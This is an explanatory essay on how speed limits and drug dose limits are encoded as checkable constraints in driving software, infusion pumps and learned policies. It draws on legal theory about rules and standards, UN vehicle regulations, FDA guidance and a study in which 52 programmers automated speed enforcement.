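# Encoding speed limits and dose limits as constraints on learning systems

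## What is being encoded, and into what

Speed limits and maximum doses were written for people to follow. A driver sees the sign and slows down. A nurse reads the prescription, checks it against the patient and sets the pump. Software now does a growing share of both jobs. To make software follow a limit in the highway code or on a drug label, an engineer first has to turn the limit into a condition that a computer can check. The encoding is that condition, together with every choice the engineer made in writing it.

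Some of those choices look trivial, such as whether a speed limit begins at the sign or a few metres after it, but others do not, such as which weight to use in a dose limit for a very obese patient. Encoding a limit is harder when the software has learned its behaviour from data, because nobody wrote that behaviour down.

### Speed limits and dose limits

Speed law usually combines a duty to choose a safe speed with a fixed maximum. Under Article 13 of the 1968 Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic*, drivers must suit their speed to the terrain, the road, the load, the weather and the traffic, so that they can stop within the distance they can see. National law must also set a maximum for every road. A driver who stays under the maximum can still breach the duty, for example by driving at 30 km/h in thick fog. Legal theorists call the fixed maximum a rule and the duty to judge a standard.

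Speed limits differ in origin and legal force. *Speed Limit Setting Handbook* (Schroeder, Neuner and colleagues, 2025), a guide for the US Federal Highway Administration, starts from statutory limits, which legislatures set for a whole class of road and which generally apply even where no sign stands. A road authority with the necessary power can set a different limit for a particular stretch after an engineering study, and must then post it. In some states, exceeding either kind of limit is unlawful in itself, while in others the law only presumes it is, and the driver can argue otherwise. An advisory speed, such as one on a plaque before a sharp bend, is not legally binding, but it can count against a driver who crashes. An engineer who encodes whatever numbers appear on signs will therefore miss the unposted statutory limits and may treat advisory speeds as law.

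Germany layers its limits in a similar way. National regulation sets a limit of 50 km/h in built-up areas, and a lower local limit is an administrative act, as the research service of the Bundestag (2019) explains. An authority can impose 30 km/h on a single stretch of road or on a whole zone. A later briefing from the Bundestag (2022) notes that the two forms restrict drivers equally but have different legal preconditions. The difference also matters for software, because a car that misses the sign at the entrance to a zone may not pass another one inside it.

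According to the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*, the general speed limit in the city is 30 km/h, with 50 or 70 km/h on certain major roads and 20 km/h in residential zones. Trams, snow ploughs and emergency vehicles on a mission are exempt. The region gives the stopping distance as 13 metres at 30 km/h and 26 metres at 50 km/h. In built-up areas, the fine is €53 for up to 10 km/h over the limit, plus €11 for each further km/h, so driving at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone costs €97. In johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), a Belgian non-profit reported that Tesla's supervised driving system broke the limit on 55% of the Brussels 30 km/h sections tested, and averaged 44 km/h on the sections where it did.

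Dose limits come from more sources than speed limits do, and most of them have less legal force. Statutes seldom fix doses, although several US states cap opioid prescriptions. The usual starting point is the drug label, which the manufacturer drafts and a regulator approves. In the United States, a doctor may lawfully prescribe more than the label recommends, so the label restricts the manufacturer's claims more tightly than it restricts prescribing. Professional societies publish advisory guidelines, though a clinician who departs from one may later have to explain why. Hospitals also set policies that their staff must follow.

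Hospital policy also affects the machine most directly. A "smart" infusion pump holds a drug library, a table of drugs with dose, volume and flow-rate details. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Infusion Pumps* (2020) describes two types of alarm based on this library. A soft stop warns that a dose is outside the expected range, and the nurse can override it. A hard stop blocks the infusion until someone reprograms the pump. The institution sets the range that triggers a hard stop, so a pump can block an infusion at a limit that no legislature or regulator has seen.

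Many infusions add a complication that no road sign has, because their limit depends on the patient's weight. Take an invented drug with a maximum of 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, in a solution of 2,000 micrograms per millilitre. A pump works in millilitres per hour, so the ceiling has to pass through a conversion:

maximum rate = (10 × weight in kg × 60) ÷ 2,000

For a 70 kg adult this gives 21 ml per hour, and for a 20 kg child it gives 6 ml per hour. The same written limit therefore produces a different threshold, the number at which the encoded condition takes effect, for each of these patients. Speed can be checked in an instant, but a maximum daily dose requires the software to keep a running total over 24 hours, including doses given by hand.

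### How a learning system chooses an action

A learning system acts through a policy, a function that takes in observations (camera images, a car's speed, the last few glucose readings) and outputs an action (brake gently, deliver 0.3 units of insulin). We can write this as a = π(o; θ), where o is the observation, a is the action and θ is a long list of numbers called parameters. A large neural network has millions or billions of them. Training sets these numbers, rather than a programmer. It starts from more or less arbitrary values and adjusts them a little at a time until the policy scores better on some measure.

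One common measure is agreement with examples. The developer collects recordings of human drivers and adjusts θ until the policy's actions resemble theirs. The policy then tends to reproduce the drivers' bad habits too. If they drove at 38 km/h on a street with a 30 km/h limit, the policy probably will as well.

The other common measure is reward, a number that scores each step while the policy acts, usually in a simulator. Training favours the parameters that bring in the largest total. A designer might award a car one point for every second it saves and deduct one for every second it spends above the limit. Training will then favour speeding wherever the time saved outweighs the deduction. A constraint, by contrast, is a condition that the system's actions must satisfy whatever else it is optimising. Adding one changes "maximise the total reward" to "maximise the total reward among the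 policies that never exceed 30 km/h in the zone". Such a constraint is easy to write down, and several families of methods exist for making a trained system satisfy it.

In a conventional program, an inspector can look for a line such as "if speed is above 30, reduce throttle" and see what happens at 31. A trained policy also has readable code, but that code only describes how to multiply and add the parameters, and the number 30 may appear nowhere in it. What the car does at 31 km/h depends on all the parameters jointly and on the details of the camera image, so engineers learn about it mostly by running the system. Tests cover a finite number of streets, and a result on one street does not guarantee the same result on another.

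Even repeating a test can be difficult. An April 2026 proposal to amend the UN rules on driver assistance, listed by the vehicle regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes clarifications on the repeatability of "non-rule-based" algorithms.

Not every system in this field learns. The checks in a smart pump are ordinary code that reads a table, and a car can run a learned policy inside conventional software.

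### Four places where a limit can enter

A designer can put the limit into the training objective, as a penalty or as a constraint on the search for good parameters. This shapes the policy's behaviour in all situations, including those no programmer listed, but does not by itself guarantee that the policy will obey the limit in any particular one.

A run-time filter, also called a shield, checks each action against a limit just before it is carried out. If the policy outputs 41 km/h where the limit is 30, the filter sends 30 to the motor instead. The filter can be short, conventional code that an inspector can read, even when the policy is opaque. A hard stop on an infusion pump does the same job, except that a nurse usually enters the proposed setting on a keypad. The filter needs correct information to work. If the map wrongly lists the street's limit as 50 km/h, the filter lets 41 through.

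The user may also set the limit. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the rules for type approval of driver assistance systems, the process by which regulators certify them for sale. It distinguishes the "driver-set maximum speed" from the "current maximum speed", up to which the system will control the vehicle. Some systems also offer a speed offset, which lets the car exceed the posted limit by a chosen margin. Insulin pumps similarly have a setting that caps the size of any single dose.

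Lastly, someone can check compliance afterwards from logs. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in service, and hospitals can study how often staff override their pumps' warnings. Monitoring doesn't prevent a violation at the time, but it can reveal a fault that recurs across thousands of vehicles. Its usefulness depends heavily on what counts as an event. The regulation defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision, with the system switched on, that leaves someone in need of medical assistance or sets off airbags or similar protective devices. This definition excludes a car that drives through a 30 km/h zone at 44 km/h without a collision.

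A single vehicle can use all four, and the numbers can differ. The developer may have trained the policy with a penalty above 30, set the filter at 33 to allow for measurement error, and let the driver select 50.

### Assistance and automation, advice and delivery

Safety depends more on the encoded limit when software controls a car or a drug infusion directly than when a driver or clinician decides whether to act on its output.

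Driver assistance systems covered by UNECE Regulation 171 steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches, but the human driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. Manufacturers must design these systems to follow national traffic rules when the system itself starts a manoeuvre, such as a lane change. The system also assists with manoeuvres the driver starts, but does not ensure that they are lawful. Because rules vary so much between countries, the regulation allows that full compliance may not be possible and relies on the driver's continued involvement to make up the difference.

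UNECE reserves the wording "shall be designed to" for requirements that are hard to verify from performance and easier to verify from the design, for instance by analysing the control strategy. That suits conventional software, but a learned policy may have little legible strategy to analyse. Verification then relies more on the regulation's other checks, which are track tests, tests on public roads and monitoring in service.

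Automated driving systems drive without a human within the conditions they were designed for, so nobody is there to notice if the car misreads a sign. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for such systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One is a draft type-approval regulation, which the United Nations (2026) circulated on 30 July. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A companion text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), requires manufacturers to document a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) for the entire driving task, and to keep monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road.

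Medicine similarly distinguishes software that advises on a dose from a device that delivers one, and US law makes a further distinction among advisory software. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program that recommends drug treatment to clinicians in line with the approved label can fall outside regulation as a medical device, but only if the clinician can independently review the basis of the recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on it. A program that calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient is a device, because its user is not a health professional and the decision is urgent. Software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is also a device, whereas a single laboratory glucose result counts as ordinary medical information.

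An infusion pump does more than advise, because it delivers the drug into the body, but a nurse normally programs the rate. An automated insulin controller adjusts delivery itself every few minutes, without anyone approving each change.

Human supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and expects it to increase when time is short. UNECE similarly says that the better a car's automated system is, the less closely the driver is likely to watch it. Driver monitoring can detect hands off the wheel or eyes off the road, but according to the regulation, it cannot directly detect whether the driver's mind is wandering.

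### From text to action

Every encoding begins with a text, which someone interprets and turns into a formula. The system then supplies facts to the formula and acts on the result. If harm follows, a person or a company is accountable for it.

| Step | Car entering a 30 km/h zone | Infusion dosed by weight |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 km/h unless signs show otherwise | At most 10 micrograms per kg per minute |
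| Interpretation | Must the car be at 30 when it reaches the sign, or start braking there? | Actual body weight or ideal body weight? |
| Formula | Speed ≤ 30 whenever the car is in the zone | (ml per hour × concentration) ÷ (60 × weight) ≤ 10 |
| Facts | Position, map, camera reading of the sign, measured speed | Weight on record, concentration in the bag |
| Action | Brake before the boundary | Run, warn or block |
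| Who answers | Driver, manufacturer or fleet operator | Prescriber, nurse, hospital or pump maker |

Writing a rule as a formula can involve unstated interpretation. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023), a survey of mathematical methods for traffic rules, gives the speed limit as G[0,T] (v(t) < vmax), meaning that at every moment t from 0 to T, the speed v stays below the maximum, vmax. The formula is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. If the limit is 30 km/h, the formula makes driving at exactly 30 km/h a violation, while German law only forbids going faster than the posted figure. The formula also has one fixed maximum, so a car that crosses from a 50 km/h road into the 30 km/h zone needs a version in which vmax changes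 with position. Neither problem is hard to fix once noticed.

Mistakes early in the chain are difficult to catch later. If a clerk records a 20 kg child as weighing 70 kg, the pump's arithmetic will be correct and the dose will fall within the threshold, so the child can receive three and a half times the maximum without setting off an alarm.

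## Rules and standards: how much is fixed in advance

How much an engineer has to interpret a limit depends on how much regulators decided in advance. "No faster than 30 km/h" leaves a few questions open, such as where the zone begins, while "a reasonable speed for the conditions" leaves almost everything open. Lawyers have argued for decades about the merits of rules like the first and standards like the second. They mostly didn't have computers in mind, but their arguments are a fairly good guide to which limits are easy to encode.

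### When the content arrives

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. With a rule, lawmakers decide before anyone acts which conduct to allow. With a standard, they leave much of that decision to whoever judges the conduct afterwards. Kaplow's example is a speed law for expressways, which could forbid driving above 55 miles per hour (a rule) or driving at an excessive speed (a standard). Under either version, a judge needs to know how fast the car was going, but under the standard the judge must also decide what speed was excessive on that stretch of road that night.

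Rules and standards differ in degree. Drivers know without a court ruling that 120 mph in fog is excessive, so a standard against excessive speed has some content from the start. A rule setting a 55 mph limit still leaves a judge to decide whether the radar reading is accurate.

Timing is also separate from detail, as Kaplow stressed. A rule can be one speed limit for a whole country or a table of limits by road, weather and vehicle weight. People often compare a simple rule with a complex standard, see that the standard gives better results, and blame the rule for being fixed in advance, when the problem is that it is too simple.

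Each form has its own costs. Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to study the problem and pick the number. Standards usually cost more to use, because every driver has to work out what the law requires and so does every court. On cost alone, a rule is the better choice when

extra cost of writing it < (saving per decision × number of decisions) + (saving per dispute × number of disputes)

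A town can either set a numerical speed limit for its streets or tell drivers to go at a reasonable speed. A highway authority has the same choice for abnormal loads, such as wind turbine blades, which in this invented example travel twenty times a year and take a different route each time.

| Cost in one year | Town, rule | Town, standard | Abnormal loads, rule | Abnormal loads, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
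| Writing the law | €200,000 | €10,000 | €200,000 | €10,000 |
| Drivers working out what it requires | 10 million × €0.01 = €100,000 | 10 million × €0.05 = €500,000 | 20 × €100 = €2,000 | 20 × €1,000 = €20,000 |
| Courts deciding disputes | 1,000 × €50 = €50,000 | 1,000 × €500 = €500,000 | 1 × €5,000 = €5,000 | 1 × €20,000 = €20,000 |
| Total | €350,000 | €1,010,000 | €207,000 | €50,000 |

The rule saves the town €660,000, because the cost of writing it is spread over ten million trips. For the abnormal loads, the rule costs €157,000 more than the standard. The difference may be larger, since an authority that wanted a number for every route would have to study every bridge and bend on all twenty, which might cost more than €200,000. The same pattern holds in medicine. Millions of people take paracetamol, so it is worth working out one maximum daily dose and printing it on the packet. A specialist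 who treats eleven patients with a rare metabolic disease will do better to judge each of them separately.

Kaplow's second consideration is behaviour, since people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. A driver who has to guess what speed a judge would later call reasonable may guess too high, or may drive very slowly to be safe.

That assumes somebody enforces the law. Pundit's *Dreaming of speeding with Friedrich Hayek*, an undated post on a New Zealand blog, describes a formal limit of 100 km/h with a 10% tolerance that the police announced, so drivers could treat 110 as the working limit. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, model this effect. When a state stops enforcing a rule, people can see fairly clearly how much they can get away with. This is harder to tell with an unenforced standard,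 so some people keep complying out of uncertainty. A clear speed limit is easy to obey and to program, but its clarity also makes it easy to exceed by a calculated amount.

### Where a rule misses its purpose

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer treated a rule as a generalisation that stands in for a purpose. A 30 km/h zone is meant to prevent injuries, and speed above 30 stands in for danger, though the match is never perfect. At four in the morning on an empty, well-lit street, driving at 38 km/h may endanger nobody, but the rule still forbids it. Schauer called a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose doesn't require it to cover. The speed limit is under-inclusive in thick fog, where it permits speeds that may be reckless. A maximum dose can also be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. A patient who has developed tolerance to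 a drug may need more than the maximum, while half the maximum may poison someone with failing kidneys.

For Schauer, a rule has to bind even when it gives the wrong result. If drivers may ignore a speed limit of 30 whenever they judge the street to be safe, the limit is only a rule of thumb and drivers decide their own speed. Pump designers face the same choice when they decide between a hard stop, which the nurse cannot override, and a soft stop, which the nurse can. A hard stop blocks the dose even when the nurse is right and the limit in the pump's drug library is wrong. A soft stop lets the nurse override a wrong limit, but it also lets a tired nurse override a correct one by mistake.

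Kaplow's distinction between when a rule is set and how detailed it is suggests a partial solution. Rule-makers can add conditions in advance, such as a speed limit of 30 by day and 50 by night, or half the dose below a certain level of kidney function. France has done something like this on its motorways, where the limit drops from 130 to 110 km/h in rain or snow, according to the European Commission. This leaves less to be covered by the duty to drive at a safe speed. But each condition is another fact that the driver or the software has to establish. They may have to decide whether drizzle counts as rain, or whether the lower limit still applies on a soaked road ten minutes after a shower.

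Questions like these arise because general words have unclear boundaries. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but the word alone doesn't settle whether roller skates are. In the talk *The Legacy of Hammurabi*, Genesereth (2021), a computer scientist who works on automating legal reasoning, adds baby strollers and horses to the example and asks at what altitude the park ends if a helicopter hovers ten feet above the grass.

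Even when a speed or dose limit is an exact number, the words that define when it applies can be open to interpretation. Some American school-zone limits apply "when children are present", and a programmer has to decide whether that includes a seventeen-year-old on the far pavement or a class behind a fence. "Adult" on a medicine packet is equally hard to apply to a sixteen-year-old who weighs 40 kg.

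Genesereth gives several reasons why laws don't list every exception: there may be too many to consider, the list would make the law very complicated, and nobody can foresee every situation. Legislators also leave words vague on purpose, so that they can agree on a text and let regulators or courts argue over the meaning later. An ambiguity in a statute may therefore be a political compromise, and an engineer who resolves it in code is picking a side.

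### What surrounds the number

Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, argued in *Problems with Rules* (1995) that presumptions, guidelines, lists of factors, and rules with excuses lie between pure rules and open-ended standards. He also warned that discretion survives under a rigid rule but often moves somewhere less visible, such as a police officer's decision about which cars to stop.

Michigan's speed law combines several of these forms. State guidance distinguishes fixed maximum limits from "prima facie" ones, which apply under most conditions. Courts can enforce the advisory speed on a yellow plaque only through the Basic Speed Law, which requires people to drive at a safe speed, so the number has legal weight only as evidence of whether a driver met that standard. Where roadworks have closed a lane, the Michigan Legislature's *Speed Restrictions* sets a limit of 45 mph unless the responsible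 authority chooses another figure "based on accepted engineering practice". Drivers there must follow a fixed rule, but the official who can change it is bound by a standard.

Brussels exempts emergency vehicles on a mission from its speed limits, a condition that a computer could probably check from a dispatch record. In Britain, under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, a speed limit ceases to apply to an ambulance on duty only if keeping to it would be likely to hinder the purpose of the journey. A crew rushing to a cardiac arrest clearly qualifies, while a crew taking a stable patient home after dialysis probably doesn't. In the many cases in between, someone has to judge how much a delay matters, so the exception to the rule is itself a standard. The ambulance driver is also still subject to the standard set by the offence of dangerous driving.

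In many places speeding is a strict liability offence, which means that the driver's knowledge and intentions make no difference to guilt. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes the common view that speed limit enforcement should therefore be straightforward to automate, and US researchers tested this idea by asking 52 programmers to do it. Genesereth gives the example of a husband driving his wife to hospital in labour. The husband has no exemption from the speed limit, so a computer comparing his speed with the limit would issue a ticket, whereas a police officer might well provide an escort. The text of the rule is the same in both cases but enforcement differs, so code that contains only the text will remove the officer's leniency even though nobody voted to abolish it.

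In medicine, "titrate to effect" means adjusting the dose in steps until the patient responds. Suppose that the invented infusion described earlier raises blood pressure, and that its label includes both this instruction and a maximum of 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Below 10, the nurse follows the standard, raising the rate and watching the monitor until the pressure is adequate for this patient. If the patient is still in shock at 10, the standard calls for a higher rate but the rule forbids it. An American label does not bind the doctor, so the maximum is in practice a strong presumption. It becomes a true rule only if the hospital programs 10 into the pump as a hard stop.

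A guideline that reads "usually avoid this drug in patients over 75" is even harder to encode. The age threshold is exact, but "usually" allows for exceptions without specifying them. A hospital could block the prescription, which would rule out the exceptions, or list the guideline on a reference page, which would do little to discourage prescribing. A warning that the doctor can override is closer to what the guideline means, but someone then has to decide whether the doctor must give a reason and which reasons are acceptable. Lawmakers and insurers make such choices too, as they did when they turned an American guideline's cautionary opioid threshold into a fixed cap.

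Most limits in driving and medicine combine a number with standards that govern when it applies, who is exempt, when to stay well below it and how harshly to treat those who exceed it. Engineers are drawn to the number because it is the part that fits into a program.

### The case for an exact instruction every time

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, proposed that technology would make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Both would be replaced by what they called a microdirective, a precise command, chosen by machine, stating what the law requires of one person in one situation. In one of their examples, a legislature would set a goal, such as keeping road deaths below a certain number, and each driver would see a permitted speed based on the weather, the hour and the driver's own record.

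The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Lawmakers put up with crude rules because tailoring the law in advance is expensive, and with vague standards because waiting for a judge is the only cheap way to tailor it.
2. Prediction is becoming cheap and accurate enough for a machine to work out which action in each situation best serves the lawmakers' goal.
3. Communication is becoming cheap enough to deliver the answer to people at the moment they need it.
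4. Lawmakers can therefore enact the goal alone and let machines translate it into a vast catalogue of commands.
5. Each command will be as clear as a rule and as well fitted to its circumstances as a standard, so the old trade-off disappears.

In Kaplow's terms, a microdirective is a very detailed rule, because its content is set before the driver acts. On this account, standards would die out because rules had become so easy to write in detail that nobody needed to wait for a court to settle what the law requires.

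Parts of this already exist. The Colorado Department of Transportation has a guide to variable speed limits on Interstate 70, with tables of suggested adjustments. Everyone passing the sign gets the same limit, so it adjusts to road conditions but not to individual drivers. An automated insulin controller comes closer to the full idea. Every few minutes, it computes an instruction for one patient, with the goal of keeping blood glucose within a target range. The controller isn't law, but it shows that premises 2 and 3 can hold together where the goal is defined by a single quantity that a sensor measures continuously.

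Premise 4 looks weakest in the road example. A machine told only to minimise road deaths would set every limit to zero. To let traffic move, the legislature has to say how much risk it will accept to save a minute of travel, and whether a risk to a cyclist counts the same as a risk to the driver who creates it. While the law said only "reasonable", nobody had to answer these questions. In *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, Casey and Niblett later identified two questions that any such project has to face: how to set the objective, and how the resulting command reaches the people who must follow it.

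A less obvious problem with Premise 2 is that developers retrain predictive models, and the new version may give a different answer about the same person. *Unstable Personalized Law* (2024), a response to a book advocating customised legal rules, examines this problem. An overnight update might change a driver's personal limit from 62 on Monday to 57 on Tuesday, with no change in the driver, the car or the road. The driver could fairly complain even if neither limit was badly wrong.

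Premise 1 is sound but incomplete, because cheaper computing can also favour standards. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* discusses much the same technology and reaches the opposite conclusion. If computers make it easy to search past decisions and predict the next one, people can find out what a standard requires, which reduces the main drawback of standards. Abramowicz (2025), in *Law's Cost Disease*, similarly considers a future in which cheaper adjudication restores the trial to a central role in the legal system.

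The two camps differ on which cost in the table technology will reduce. For Casey and Niblett, it is the cost of writing a detailed rule. If that fell from €200,000 to €10,000 for the abnormal loads, the rule's total would fall to €17,000, below the standard's €50,000. The Law & Liberty essay is about technology that reduces the cost of using a standard. If town drivers could learn what was reasonable for one cent a trip, and courts could settle a dispute for €50, the standard's total would fall to €160,000, below the rule's €350,000. Which cost will fall faster is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between roads and hospitals. In a later lecture, *The Short Happy Life of Rules and Standards*, Casey went further and argued that the line between the two forms is less clear than most scholars presume and may be nearing the end of its useful life. That may be right for legal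 theory, but the line between what a text has settled and what it has left open is still useful to someone writing an encoding.

### Losing the room to argue

A more basic objection is that something valuable is lost even if the predictions are good. Hildebrandt (2020) makes this objection in *Code-Driven Law* to legal norms that a legislature, an agency or a party to a contract has written as computer code.

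Hildebrandt begins with legal text written in ordinary language, which people can read in different ways. Anyone affected by one reading can argue for another, and an independent court then has to settle the matter and give reasons for its choice. She considers this a large part of the rule of law because it denies both the legislature and the administration the last word on what the law means.

Code needs conditions in the form "if this, then that", which work only once somebody has removed the ambiguity. Removing ambiguity is an act of interpretation, so the programmer who writes the condition has interpreted the law and, if the code also executes itself, has applied it too. Code-driven law thus combines three jobs that constitutions separate. In her phrase, it folds "enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke".

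Hildebrandt also argues that nobody can list all future circumstances, partly because people change their behaviour in response to the rules and predictions that others apply to them. A court can extend "reasonable" to a situation that no legislator imagined, but a coded condition keeps working as written, which is why she says that code "freezes the future". Programmers can add branches for new cases, but there will always be some they haven't covered. Machine learning doesn't solve this, she argues, because someone still has to specify what the system will do with the model's output, for instance by setting the score at which it acts. The power to interpret the law passes to the people who choose the model's input features and label its training data, though few of them would describe their work that way.

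One reply is that a car's speed filter is not law. Hildebrandt herself, in a later position paper, reserves the term "computational law" for systems whose output has legal effect. The statute, not a filter set at 30, makes driving at 31 an offence, and a court can still find that the developer misread the statute. This is correct and partly answers the objection, but it helps less when the software acts at once. If a hard stop blocks an infusion at three in the morning, the doctor needs it lifted within minutes, and a court ruling two years later that the threshold was too low would mainly help later patients.

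Genesereth offers a more practical defence of encoding law. He points out that Newtonian mechanics is wrong, yet we use it nearly all the time and have special techniques for the rare cases where it fails. Encoded law could work the same way, with courts handling the failures, and he compares judges to programmers debugging the statute book. His favourite application is a device that acts like a friendly policeman in the back seat, telling the driver the speed limit and where a U-turn is legal. The defence seems to me convincing for a device that gives advice, because a driver who knows better can ignore it, but weaker for a device that enforces the law. The analogy also holds only if somebody notices the failures and can take them to court. A patient who received slightly too little of a drug because a pump capped the dose may never learn that there was anything to contest.

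Courts also sometimes fix in advance what a standard requires. In 1927 the US Supreme Court held in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* that a driver at a railway crossing who could not tell whether a train was coming should stop and, if necessary, get out and look. This turned the standard of reasonable care into something close to a rule. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, getting out would have been futile and possibly dangerous for the driver, and the court backed away from the requirement. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, studies how courts turn standards into rules, and the doctrines by which the Supreme Court sometimes forbids lower courts to do so. He thinks the court should use such prohibitions sparingly because they keep lower courts from developing the law.

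Fixing an interpretation is a normal and often useful part of law. Mr Pokora succeeded because the earlier reasoning was public and he had somewhere to challenge it. An encoding can have both features if its owner publishes the threshold with the reasons for it and gives people a quick way to challenge it. A soft stop on a pump allows a modest version of such a challenge. A nurse who disagrees with the warning can override it, which leaves a record that the hospital can use to correct the library.

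Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie continued the dispute in *The Legal Singularity* (2023), which defends a legal system built around computational specification and real-time prediction. According to Markou (2026), whom they count among their opponents, they class Hildebrandt as one of the "essentialists" and answer her on those terms; Markou replies with a structural critique that he thinks the book's defences were not designed to meet. Much of this dispute need not be resolved for speed and dose limits. Hildebrandt's objection is strong against a hard limit that claims to encode "reasonable", but weak against a filter that encodes "30 km/h", because the rule's text already left little to argue about.

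### Encoding a standard makes new policy

An engineer has to make only a few choices to encode a rule, mostly about measurement and boundaries, so two engineers working separately should produce fairly similar encodings. To encode a standard, an engineer has to supply content that the lawmakers or clinicians left out, and in doing so makes new law or new clinical policy.

The duty in the Vienna convention to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance one can see sounds almost like a formula, but the speed it permits depends on the braking and reaction time the engineer assumes. Suppose fog has cut visibility to 13 metres on a road with a 50 km/h limit. Brussels gives 13 metres as the stopping distance at 30 km/h, which fits a one-second reaction time and braking at about 7.5 metres per second squared, a firm stop on a dry road. On those assumptions the encoded threshold is 30 km/h. If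 the engineer assumes a slippery road and halves the braking, it falls to about 25 km/h. With dry-road braking and a driver who takes two seconds to react, it is about 20 km/h. If software drives and reacts in half a second, it rises to almost 39 km/h.

The convention doesn't specify which of these figures to use. An engineer who picks one is deciding how much risk other people on a foggy road should bear, and an engineer who picks the last is also deciding that automated cars may go faster in fog than human drivers can. That might be a sensible policy, but the convention's drafters had no view on it in 1968.

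"Titrate to effect" needs even more filling in. A controller that adjusts the blood pressure drug needs a target pressure, a step size, a waiting time between steps and a point at which it stops adjusting the dose and alerts staff. A nurse sets these from training and from looking at the patient, and sets them differently for a young trauma victim than for an old man with chronic high blood pressure. Once a hospital specifies a target of 65 mmHg and a five-minute wait, it has a treatment protocol, which doctors can reasonably expect to review like any other.

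A learned policy is fixed in advance, even though nobody has to write its content down. A car trained on human driving may slow sensibly in fog, but the developer fixed its behaviour when training ended, before the car met that particular fog. By Kaplow's test of timing, this makes the policy more like a rule than a standard, although neither the driver nor a judge can look it up as they could an ordinary rule.

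## From legal text to a formula a computer can check

Engineers who encode the same plain rule can write very different programs. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits and gave them all the same recording of a car's commute. Some of the programs issued no tickets for the trip, and others issued hundreds.

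### Fifty-two programs, one commute

The recording came from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer and covered about an hour. The researchers added a file of speed limits compiled by hand. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks to finish. Accounts of their instructions differ slightly. Most likely, one group had to implement "the letter of the law", another had to implement its intent, and the third received a written specification, reviewed by a computer scientist and a lawyer, along with a spoken briefing on it.

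The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, the Oxford Uehiro Centre reports. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) later stated that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets on the one-hour trip, along a route with at most two police cars and often none. The specification reduced but did not eliminate the disagreement between programs.

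A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, so nobody has to decide how many offences a driver commits by speeding for a whole minute. The Prius kept producing readings, so each programmer had to decide whether to count every reading above the limit as an offence, merge consecutive readings into one offence, or let the length of the episode determine how serious it was. They also had to decide whether to forgive small excesses, as most officers do. One reason to forgive them was that, in the data, the car went over the limit on hills even with the cruise control set exactly at it.

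An invented trace shows how much these choices matter. A car is driving in a 30 km/h zone, and its speed, read once a second, is 28, 31, 34, 31 and 29 km/h.

| What the program counts | Violations |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 30 | 3 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 30 | 1 |
| Every reading above 33 (a 10% tolerance) | 1 |
| Each period of at least two seconds above 33 | 0 |

Counting every reading makes the result depend on how often the sensor takes them. If the sensor takes ten readings a second instead, and the speed changes steadily between the original readings, the count rises from 3 to 28 with no change in the driving. Merging readings counts a new offence every two seconds for a driver who hovers at the limit, alternating between 31 and 30, but only one offence for a driver who holds a steady 60.

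Nearly all the programmers told the researchers they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). One said she would if she could add a back door for herself. The researchers recommended that a standards body oversee such systems and that the code stay open to inspection. They also cautioned against leaving the coding to outside contractors, because seemingly minor details had to be decided by someone with the authority to make rules.

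A gap between the written rule and the enforced one can also be intentional. *Inside Baseball* (2026) found such a gap in the automated system for calling balls and strikes, even though the written rule is clear. A speed tolerance is the same kind of gap, and it does less harm if someone chooses it openly than if it is an accident of one programmer's code.

### From the road code to a formula

The students went more or less straight from the limit to the program. Researchers who formalise traffic law write down the intermediate steps, so that a lawyer can object to a particular choice without reading code. Two groups in Munich published such methods for German motorways and similar roads in 2020: Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, and Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*.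 Their procedures are broadly similar but differ in detail.

The first step is to collect the law, and the statute alone is rarely enough. The German road code, for instance, regulates overtaking without defining it, and courts have since held that simply passing another vehicle counts. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore drew on court decisions and lawyers' advice as well as the road code and the Vienna convention. Esterle and colleagues then split each rule into a premise, which describes when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which describes what the driver must do. For a 30 km/h zone, the premise is that the car is in the zone, and the conclusion is that it goes no faster than 30 km/h. A rule without a premise always applies.

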